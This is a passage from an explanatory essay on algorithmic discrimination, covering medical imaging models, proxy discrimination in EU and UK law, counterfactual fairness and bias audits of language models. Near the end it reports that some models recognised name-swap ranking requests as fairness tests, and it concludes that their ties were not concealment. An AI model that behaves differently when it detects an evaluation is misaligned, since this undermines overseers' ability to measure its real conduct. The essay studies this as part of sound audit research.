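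*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological differences largely drive race prediction from X-rays. It compares the images that a race classifier was most confident about and finds, among other things, that the groups differed in how often the images were normal. This is weak evidence about the classifier, which may not use that difference, and Gichoya and colleagues had found that diagnoses predict race poorly. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

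Being able to extract race from an image does not show that a diagnostic model uses it, and patients have more reason to care whether the model does. Sutariya and Petersen froze a disease model and trained a second model to predict race from its internal features. The second model's AUC was about 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues got from networks trained to recognise race.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one hospital and found that models containing more demographic information tended to make more unequal errors. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models that label an image as healthy. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts, but the correlation could also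 come from a third factor that affects both, such as how a model was trained.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, August 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. It found no significant racial difference in how well any model ranked images with a disease above images without it. But each model used one threshold for everybody, and at that threshold false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 disease-free images, respectively. The pattern appeared even when the image-processing part of the model had random, untrained weights.

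None of these models received race as an input, but patients of different races still got different rates of false alarms. A hospital may be able to reduce these gaps by adjusting thresholds, without retraining the model.

### The wrong outcome

In other cases the problem is what the model predicts, and removing inputs would not help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra help.

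The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital and compared patients with the same score. At the cutoff for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) mentions one possible explanation, which is that Black patients had more difficulty getting care.

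Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

Even a perfect prediction of cost would not have solved the problem, because the hospital wanted to know who was ill and the program predicted who would be expensive. The bank's case is quite different because the bank does want to know what it is predicting, which is who will repay, but it gets information about sex in the process.

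### When a proxy becomes the characteristic

In 1981, Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch training centre for young adults. The selection committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. Although all the applicants were women, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

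Lawyers say that pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex. A decision based on a criterion with such a link counts as a decision based on the characteristic itself, so the employer usually cannot justify it. With any looser proxy, the claimant has to rely on indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. A great deal therefore depends on where courts draw the line, and the cases that Weerts and colleagues discuss do not draw it in quite the same place:

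| Criterion | Characteristic | The court's view of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (*Dekker*) | Sex | Inextricable |
| A pension age of 60 for women and 65 for men (*James*) | Sex | Exact correspondence |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry (*Maruko*) | Sexual orientation | Inextricable |
| Wearing any visible sign of belief at work (*WABE*) | Religion | Not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief |
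| Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of belief (*WABE*) | Religion | Liable to be direct discrimination |
| Country of birth (*Jyske Finans*) | Ethnic origin | Not inextricable |

British judges ask whether everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. Some people with the characteristic may be unaffected, as with the swimming pool's policy, which harmed only men aged 60 to 64. The EU court seems to be less strict. It accepted that a ban on wearing large signs at work could discriminate directly because certain religions require them, even though some people wear them for political reasons.

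The three variables in the bank example do not meet the British test even when they agree, because 1.5% of the people with three male values are women, and the bank refuses them too. A rule against anyone listed as a "husband" would be much easier to challenge, because the word refers to men. The census data contain one female husband, but that entry may well be a mistake.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts are looking for a deterministic connection, though no court has said so. They think it is useful to ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the characteristic. A pregnant woman, for example, would not be pregnant but for her sex. Even a perfect correlation may not be enough. All 23 people in the census data who were born in Laos are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but it does not follow that they would have been born elsewhere if their race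 had been different.

A proxy can also consist of several variables that are harmless on their own. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither having gone there nor being over 50 reveals a person's sex, but everyone over 50 who went there may be a man. A person would probably notice a hiring rule that required both, but a model could find such a combination among hundreds of variables without anyone noticing. Nobody knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

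These possibilities support Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's argument for treating some algorithmic bias as direct discrimination. European law already treats some criteria as equivalent to a protected characteristic. If a model uses such a criterion to give someone a worse score, the law should treat it the same way whether the criterion came from a person or a training program. The model's accuracy would not make this lawful either, since the EU court ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could not use gender to set premiums even though gender helps to predict claims.

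One objection is that the argument may apply to very few systems. If British courts insist on exact correspondence, it will not cover most statistical proxies, including ones that do a lot of harm. If courts instead accepted a 98.5% match, it would be hard to say why 94% or 80% was not enough, and many accurate models would become unlawful without any chance to justify them. The X-ray models could be among them, even if they saved many lives.

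Proxy discrimination is also difficult to prove. Weerts and colleagues separate a proxy's capacity to reveal a characteristic from the model's use of it, and a claimant needs to show both. Gichoya and colleagues showed that X-rays have this capacity, but researchers still disagree about whether models use it. An investigator can test a simple proxy by changing its value, running the model again and checking whether the score falls. To test an image this way, she would need two pictures that differ only in skin colour. If she searches through thousands of combinations of variables, some will match a protected group by chance.

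Even using a proxy may not be enough to establish discrimination, because the proxy must be a reason for the result and have influenced it significantly. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the breakup was the reason for the dismissal, and her sex was only part of the background. It is hard to say what separates a reason from the background inside a neural network.

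The American scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose work Weerts and colleagues describe, draw a different line by asking why the proxy predicts the outcome. Suppose an insurer charges more to members of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs only because it reveals who has the gene, so this is proxy discrimination. Now suppose a hiring model favours applicants with a large vocabulary, and education enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. The model will disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts performance because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this an ordinary case of disparate impact. Their distinction seems sensible, but it requires a causal account that the training program does not provide. It also gives claimants less protection than the European approach does, since Prince and Schwarcz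 treat proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact, which a company can try to justify.

### Dog owners and clicks

An algorithm can group people by traits that are not proxies for any protected characteristic. Dutch insurers have charged more to people whose house number includes a letter, such as 4A. Lenders have judged applicants by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, observe that the law can fail to cover browser types and house numbers because they are not protected characteristics, although using them may still be unfair if it reinforces inequality.

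In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Sandra Wachter uses the term "algorithmic groups" for groups that algorithms sort people into but no law lists. Some, like dog owners and video gamers, make sense to people, while others, like everyone whose mouse movements follow a certain statistical pattern, do not. If a group correlates with a protected one, existing law can treat it as a proxy, but Wachter thinks such correlations are rare in practice. That is open to doubt, because people's choice of browser probably correlates with their age or income, and several weak correlations can be combined into a stronger one. Still, evidence that dog owners are slightly more likely to be women would not help a rejected dog owner much in court.

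The EU court has been unwilling to add new grounds. It held that neither obesity nor sickness is a protected ground, although the effects of obesity may sometimes amount to a disability. In *Parris*, a pension scheme covered only partners whom members had married or entered a civil partnership with before turning 60. The claimant's relationship could not be legally recognised until he was older than that. He lost because the court found no discrimination by age or sexual orientation separately and would not combine the two into a new category. The court is therefore unlikely to protect a group defined only by a behaviour such as scrolling too fast.

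Wachter considers three ways of bringing algorithmic groups under the law and rejects all of them. The groups usually lack what protected groups have in common, such as a history of oppression or a shared identity. A program that marks down dog owners does not regard them as inferior. And there may be no stable group of favoured people with whom to compare them. Her own argument starts from what the law is for:

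1. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to let people plan their lives and have a fair chance of getting basic goods, such as education, work, credit, housing and health care.
2. To plan, people need some control over the criteria by which others judge them. The criteria should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least by common sense.
3. The law is suspicious of decisions based on immutable characteristics because people cannot control them.
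4. AI systems create criteria that people cannot control either. A person may not know what the criterion is (opacity) or may know it too vaguely to act on it. It may change as the model learns (instability). It may depend on behaviour that is involuntary or recorded without the person's knowledge, such as eye movements. Or it may correspond to no concept that people have.
5. These criteria are therefore immutable in practice and do the same kind of harm that the law already tries to prevent, even though no prejudice is involved.

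Wachter concludes that the law should treat such groups as having an artificially immutable characteristic. This would not ban the criteria outright. She also defends a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require a company to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the decision, its inferences are relevant, and its methods are reliable. People could challenge the result afterwards.

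The fourth premise is the most convincing. A student who knows that a university wants good grades can study, but a job applicant can do little about how her pupils dilate. Wachter is also right that transparency would not solve this, since telling the applicant about her pupils does not give her control over them.

The third premise is weaker. The law protects religion, marriage and pregnancy, which people can often choose, and it allows universities to select for intelligence and basketball teams to select for height. Wachter acknowledges these examples and says she wants only to establish a lack of control, leaving open whether a given use is justified. But then immutability matters less than the theory's name suggests, and the main question is whether the company has a good reason for using the trait.

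A bank that announced it would not lend to dog owners would pose a difficulty for Wachter's theory. The rule would be clear and stable, and people could comply by giving up their dogs. On her theory the criterion would no longer be artificially immutable, but it would be just as silly. She could still object that owning a dog has no sensible connection to lending, but that is an objection to irrational decisions, and she accepts that anti-discrimination law gives nobody a general right to rational decisions.

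The instability of these groups makes planning harder, but it may also spread the harm across more people. Someone who loses one loan because of her scrolling speed may get the next one from a lender with a different model, whereas a Black applicant in a prejudiced society can expect the same treatment repeatedly. The harm is not spread in this way if most lenders buy the same software.

### Whether to protect the poor

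Poverty is a much stronger candidate for protection than dog ownership. Poor people know that they are poor, other people often look down on them for it, and the disadvantage carries over from school to work to housing. Poverty meets several of the tests that Wachter's algorithmic groups fail, so the case for protecting poor people does not depend on her theory.

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026), a 2026 paper by Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius on "automated poverty" explores whether the EU should add socio-economic status to its protected grounds. It sets out the arguments on both sides and gives an example of how a ban with exceptions could work. Hacker and Zuiderveen Borgesius are concerned about pricing software that charges poorer people more, and about governments that use algorithms to look for welfare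 fraud while giving less attention to rich people who avoid tax.

Others have proposed the same reform for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Peterman's *Socioeconomic Status Discrimination* (2018) notes that US courts have refused to treat poverty as a protected characteristic under the Constitution, and argues that legislators should add socio-economic status to the statutes on employment, housing, education, voting, credit and public accommodations. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Policy Statement on Socio Economic Status as a ground of discrimination* supports a similar ground. It argues that people are excluded from jobs and services because of their low socio-economic status, and that this exclusion worsens inequalities of income and wealth.

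Machines may also be able to detect poverty from chest X-rays. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict from these images whether a patient had public or private insurance, which in the US is a rough guide to income. They used only images that showed no disease, from patients under 65, because older Americans usually get public insurance whatever their income. The best model reached an AUC of 0.70 at one hospital and 0.68 at another. Age, race and sex alone gave at most 0.59, and a model trained only on white patients did nearly as well as the original. The models might be detecting differences in equipment and procedures or the effects of hardship on the body, but the study does not establish which. As with race, nobody has shown that diagnostic models use this information to the disadvantage of poor patients, but if the law protected socio-economic status, a hospital would have reason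 to check whether its models do.

### The case against longer lists

The most obvious problem with protecting socio-economic status is that a person's finances are often a legitimate reason for a decision. A lender has to consider whether an applicant can afford the repayments, and a landlord whether a tenant can pay the rent. Race and religion are irrelevant to nearly all such decisions, so the law can forbid their use with few exceptions. A ban on considering income would need so many exceptions that they might determine what the law allows more than the ban itself.

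Wachter reports a second objection, that employers and lenders should not have to ignore accurate information to correct injustices they did not cause, and that compensation is a job for society as a whole. Supporters of anti-discrimination law reject this argument in cases of race and sex, but it is stronger in cases of poverty, which governments can reduce directly through taxes and benefits.

Each new ground also makes compliance harder. To find out whether a model disadvantages poor applicants, a company must define poverty and collect data on it, which may mean asking intrusive questions. More grounds mean more comparisons and more false alarms. A company that runs twenty independent tests at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to show a disparity by chance. The problem is worse for groups based on clicks, because these groups may exist for only a few weeks and their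 members don't know they belong.

An alternative is to leave the list open. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights names several grounds and then adds "other status", so courts can extend it without new legislation. An open list can cover unfamiliar kinds of unfairness, but companies cannot know in advance which criteria a court will reject. Wachter's right to reasonable inferences avoids lists altogether by requiring a justification whichever group is affected. That would protect the dog owner and the woman judged on her pupils, but it would also require every company that uses such a system for important decisions to defend its criteria.

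Legislators can also protect part of a person's economic position. The US credit statute lets a lender judge whether an applicant can repay by asking how much she earns and how reliable her income is. It forbids the lender to mark her down because the income comes from public assistance, which protects her from the assumption that people on benefits do not repay.

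## The test of changing only the characteristic

Under the counterfactual test, a characteristic was a criterion if changing it, and nothing else, would change the decision. For example, a lender may be forbidden to mark people down for living on public assistance. In principle, an investigator can easily check whether the lender complies by submitting the same application twice, with the same amount of equally reliable income, once from wages and once from benefits. If the lender approves the first and refuses the second, the source of the income was a criterion. British judges applied much the same test in the case of Mr James and the swimming pool.

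The hard part is "nothing else". Researchers use three versions of the test, which change different things and can disagree about the same program.

### Columns, names and causes

The simplest version of the test changes only the value recorded for the characteristic. In the relabelling experiment, changing the sex code got the low-income man his loan. But a blind model has no such value to change, so it passes automatically, however much its other inputs reveal about the characteristic.

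The second version changes a name or a word in a file, for example by replacing Greg Baker with Jamal Washington on an otherwise identical résumé. Economists have long tested human employers this way by sending them fictitious applications. In the best-known experiment, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than applicants with distinctively Black ones. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The method suits language models well because each test costs almost nothing and, if every application goes in a separate request, the model cannot compare the two versions.

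The third version changes the characteristic and whatever it causes. If a woman would have had a different career as a man, the test compares her with the man who had that career.

### Sex, career breaks and a score

The causal version comes from *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues published in 2017. It requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. The equations include background variables, U, which stand for unrecorded facts about a person that none of the recorded variables cause. A prediction Ŷ, which can be a score or a decision, is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

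P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible result y and every other value a′ of the characteristic. The arrow in A←a′ means that the modeller sets A to a′ and recalculates everything that depends on it. Both sides are conditional on the same x and a because both concern the same actual person. The left side is the probability of result y for her as she is, and the right side is the probability of y if her characteristic had been different.

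Take a program that scores job applicants by the length of their career breaks. Sex affects breaks, because women more often stop work to look after children, and breaks affect the score:

B = 2A + U

Ŷ = 80 − 5B

Here B is the number of years out of work, A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U is the time the person would have taken off anyway, because of illness or travel, for instance. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75. Anna has a three-year break, so she scores 65 and gets no interview. The test then takes three steps:

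1. Abduction: infer Anna's background from her record. Since 3 = 2 + U, her U is 1.
2. Action: set A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: recalculate the rest. Her break would have lasted one year and her score would have been 75.

Anna would have got the interview if she were a man, so the program fails the causal test. It passes the other two versions because it has no column for sex, and if someone changed "Anna" to "Adam" in the file and left the three-year break, the score would still be 65.

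Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the characteristic does not affect. The employer could score applicants on U, with Ŷ = 80 − 5U, which gives Anna 75 whether she is a woman or a man. But the employer has to calculate U from the break and the applicant's sex, so the formula becomes Ŷ = 80 − 5B + 10A, which adds ten points for women. If an investigator changes Anna's sex code but not her break, her score falls from 75 to 65. This formula passes the causal test but fails the column test, the opposite of the earlier formula's results. A man with a two-year break, who scores 70 and loses out to Anna, may well call the ten points direct discrimination.

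Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car ignores race and overcharges people of that race. If it also used their race, it could subtract the part of the preference that has nothing to do with driving.

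The causal test is harder to accept in the career-break example if skills really do fade during a break. Anna's skills have then faded for three years, whatever the reason for her break, yet the test requires the employer to ignore two of those years. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, pointing out that even a perfect prediction of who will default on a loan is counterfactually unfair if race affects default, for example because prejudiced employers kept some borrowers out of work. Supporters see this as the purpose of the test, since it stops the lender from passing on an earlier injustice. But the lender will still lose money, even though it did not cause the injustice. Some versions of the test compromise by letting the characteristic affect the decision through certain routes, but then somebody has to decide which routes are fair.

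The result also depends on the equations. Suppose that men take two years off on average and women take four. The equation above fits those averages, but so does B = (1 + A) × V, in which a woman's break is twice as long as it would have been if she were a man. On this equation Anna's V is 1.5, so as a man she would have scored 72.5 and still missed the interview. The records might help to choose between the equations, because on the second one women's breaks should vary twice as much as men's. But nobody ever observes Anna as a man, so part of the choice is always an assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that the definition has no content until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) treats the reliance on assumptions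 as an advantage, because intuitive ideas of fairness already rest on causal assumptions and a causal model makes them explicit. That seems right for researchers who can argue over a diagram, but it is less help to Anna, whose case may depend on which diagram the court accepts.

Researchers also disagree about whether the causal test adds anything to demographic parity. If men and women have the same range of other reasons for taking time off, the corrected score has the same distribution in both groups, so any cutoff gives them the same interview rate. Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, an employer could interview the half of the men with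 the shortest breaks and the half of the women with the longest. The interview rates would be equal, but nearly everyone would have got a different decision if their sex had been different.

### Whether anyone can change only sex

The test assumes that a person's sex is separate from her career. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption is mistaken about what sex and race are.

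Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal methods Kusner and colleagues use, draws one arrow from sex directly to admission and a second path through choice of department. He can then estimate the direct effect of sex by holding the department fixed. This works only if each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without affecting the others, an assumption called modularity.

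Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain what is wrong with the assumption by comparing sex with religion. Going to Mass and believing in the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, so it would be odd to say that they cause someone to be Catholic or that being Catholic causes them. Yet a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects even if every Catholic started going to synagogue on Saturdays. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in the same way. Men apply to mathematics departments more than women do, and people bring up boys to regard mathematics as suitable for them. These facts help to make sex the social position it is, and they make sex discrimination worse than arbitrary unkindness about a bodily feature. A researcher who holds them fixed while "changing sex" has removed much of what she meant to study.

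On this view, the expectation that Anna will stop work to raise children is part of what being a woman involves in her society. The equation B = 2A + U represents her sex as a separate cause of that expectation, as if her sex could exist without it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that it is quite easy to tell a decision-maker that a particular candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and to see what he decides. They deny only that this isolates the effect of Catholicism in general.

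Defenders of name-swapping can build their reply on that concession. A hiring program receives only a file, and an auditor can change the file without changing anybody's race. The auditor therefore does not need a theory of what race is to show that the program treats Jamal worse than Greg. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), whose *AgentFairBench* is a set of such tests, claim only to alter a surface signal of how people perceive an applicant. They disclaim the stronger guarantee of the causal version.

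The reply works, but the auditor still has to choose which details to change. Suppose Jamal went to a historically Black college. If she changes only his name, to Greg, the file still suggests that the applicant is Black. If she changes the college too, the employer can say that she has altered a qualification. To decide which details to treat as signals of race and which as merits, she needs a view about what race consists of, which is what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann asked for.

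So the objection is strongest against the causal version and weakest against the name swap. It hardly affects cases like the swimming pool one, where the rule itself depends on the characteristic.

### The first audits of language models

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, carried out the first large audit of this kind, published as *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to write yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a mortgage, a visa or parole. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". They then measured how each group's log odds of a "yes" differed from those of 60-year-old white men. A difference of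 1 is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

Without any special instruction, Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes when the person was a woman, non-binary or not white, and less likely when the person was over 60. The advantages were much smaller when the prompt implied race and gender through names instead of stating them, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that one possible cause was training meant to counteract racism and sexism, which may have made the model more favourable to those groups in general.

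They also rewrote the prompts. Emotional phrasing ("I really just want to make the right call here") increased the differences and a formal bulleted list reduced them, but neither changed their direction. Some added instructions had a larger effect. Telling the model that the law forbids it to consider protected characteristics, or asking it to imagine that they had been removed from the profile, cut the average score to about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model had not simply started to give everyone the same answer. Karvonen and Marks later found that anti-bias instructions stop working once a hiring prompt contains realistic detail.

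"Yes" was supposed to be good news for the person in all 70 scenarios, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human raters saw only 29 of them. In two scenarios, about blocking a caller and suspending an account, the person would want a "no", so favourable treatment counted as discrimination. These two could hardly have produced the overall pattern, but they could mislead someone who looked at either decision separately.

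An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, concentrated on hiring. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn education, experience and skills, and gave each one a random name that suggested a race and a sex. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored every résumé from 0 to 100. The résumés did not come in matched pairs, but with so many of them the groups should have been equally qualified on average. An and colleagues also calculated what would happen if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, which was about 35% of applicants:

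| Group | Score compared with white men | Chance of being hired compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.38 points higher | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| White women | 0.22 points higher | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Black men | 0.30 points lower | 1.4 percentage points lower |

An audit of race alone would have missed most of this. Black applicants as a whole scored just 0.07 points below white ones, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the disadvantage for Black men.

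### How six groups can look biased when there is no bias

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to know how much of a difference is noise. Auditors usually measure this by submitting an identical application twice. Morla and colleagues found they had been making this comparison wrongly, and that anyone auditing several groups at once can make the same mistake.

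The benchmark contains invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appears under six kinds of name, one for each combination of three racial groups (white, Black and Hispanic) and two sexes. In an early draft, the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest of each profile's six scores and compared it with the gap between two runs of the same profile under the same name. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, and they took this for substantial bias.

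The problem can be illustrated with dice. When someone rolls two dice, the average gap between the highest and lowest numbers is 1.9, and with six dice it is 4.1, even though the dice are identical. The gap grows because more dice give more chances of a very high or very low number.

Morla and colleagues prove this for any kind of noise with a finite average. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is x or less. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of k scores is then

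E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The part in square brackets is the probability that the level x lies between the lowest and highest scores. This happens unless all k scores are at or below x, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. For bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one point, the expected gap is 1.13 points for two scores and 2.53 for six, so the ratio is 2.25 even without bias. The ratio is 1.5 for three groups and 2.7 for ten. Nearly all the apparent bias in the early draft was therefore an artefact.

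The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a program approves one application in ten at random, two runs of the same application will get different decisions 18% of the time. Six versions of it will get a mix of approvals and rejections 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

To correct the error, the auditor has to compare the observed gap among six scores with the gap that chance alone would produce among six scores. Morla and colleagues estimated the chance gap by running each profile several times under the same name and measuring how much the scores varied. They did this for 40 combinations of a model, a type of decision and a style of prompt. The observed gap exceeded the chance gap in 32 combinations under the uncorrected method and in 10 under the corrected one. In most of those 10, the model gave almost the same score on every run, so the ratio of the observed gap to the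 chance gap has a divisor close to zero and means little.

A gap of normal size can still include a small bias if the same group keeps coming last. Morla and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones.

The final study contains 7,909 decisions by four models, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Each decision was a single answer to a prompt, so none of the models acted as an agent in any strong sense, despite the benchmark's name. Of 34 combinations, four showed a consistent difference between the groups after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, applicants with white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model advanced 50% of the applicants with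 white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. That is a ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rough warning sign of disparate impact.

This is weak evidence that current models disfavour white men. Two more combinations narrowly missed statistical significance, and in one of them Black men's names ranked last, with the widest gap in the study. The hiring test used only 24 profiles, so it had about a two-thirds chance of detecting a moderate bias, defined as half the size of the random variation. Morla and colleagues say the direction of the bias is the result a replication is most likely to overturn.

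### Other audits of recent models

The largest of the recent hiring audits did find an advantage for Black applicants in many models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US jobs, identical except for the name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended calling white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the later models favoured women. An audit of this size can detect gaps of less than one point, which an audit of 24 profiles could not.

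*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used profiles from AgentFairBench to test five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.05 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check that their method could detect bias. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it was unreliable for disparities of 0.10 or less, which is the size in dispute.

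*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on patients in pain, signalling race and sex with either explicit labels or names. Human doctors undertreat pain in minority patients, so models that learned from medical writing might do the same. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in estimated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. But for opioids, the study's first part could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model made a far larger difference. One configuration gave white male patients the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses, while another gave it to the same patients in 93%. A hospital that checks only whether its model treats Black and white patients alike could miss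 this variation.

### Why audits disagree

Differences between older and newer models do not fully explain the disagreements. Gao and colleagues' results fit a pattern in which older models are biased against minorities and newer ones are neutral or biased in their favour, but other results do not. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé audits of a single version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B was biased against Asian and Black résumés, while Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in the same model.

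Audits disagree partly because they set different tasks. An and colleagues asked for a score, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no". The wording of the job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) finds that inclusive language in an advertisement can lead models to favour non-white candidates, and that language about cultural fit can have the opposite effect. Two auditors who test the same model with different advertisements could therefore correctly report opposite biases.

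The way the auditor signals race may matter even more. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled that the user was Black or white with a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or, for Black users, African American dialect. For each signal, they measured how the answers differed from those given to a user with no stated identity. These differences had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of signal was the same, but only 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same race. The differences therefore depended more on the kind of signal than on the race. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

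Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names of different races, the models tied them every time. Asked what such a request was for, they said 89% of the time that it was a fairness or bias test. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and were just as likely to call those a bias test. This design therefore cannot reveal a preference, and the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding one. When the applications also differed in quality, the models could rank them, and volunteered that they were in a fairness test only 2% of the time. In those rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.1 of a place, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

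Finally, the test can produce false alarms. If no model had any bias, Young and Matthews could still have expected about 69 of their 1,386 comparisons to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. An auditor who reported only the most striking of these could have made almost any group appear to be the victim of bias.

### What a name signals besides race

Even a careful name audit measures more than the effect of race, because names also suggest social class and birthplace, and some are more familiar or easier to pronounce than others. Morla and colleagues asked people and models what the names in their benchmark suggested. Everyone identified the intended race of every name, but impressions of social class also followed race closely. One model rated the Hispanic names as belonging to someone born abroad 70% of the time, and another did so 100% of the time, compared with at most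 10% for the Black and white names. If a model marks down José Hernández, the audit cannot show whether it did so because he seems Hispanic or because he seems to be an immigrant.

Some names also have associations beyond the group they signal. If an audit uses only one name for each group, an effect of the name "Todd" looks like an effect of being a white man. Young and Matthews therefore recommend using several names per group, and Morla and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out one first name at a time. In hiring, removing a single name changed the gap between groups by up to 3.3 points, a larger change than any of the four significant differences they found.

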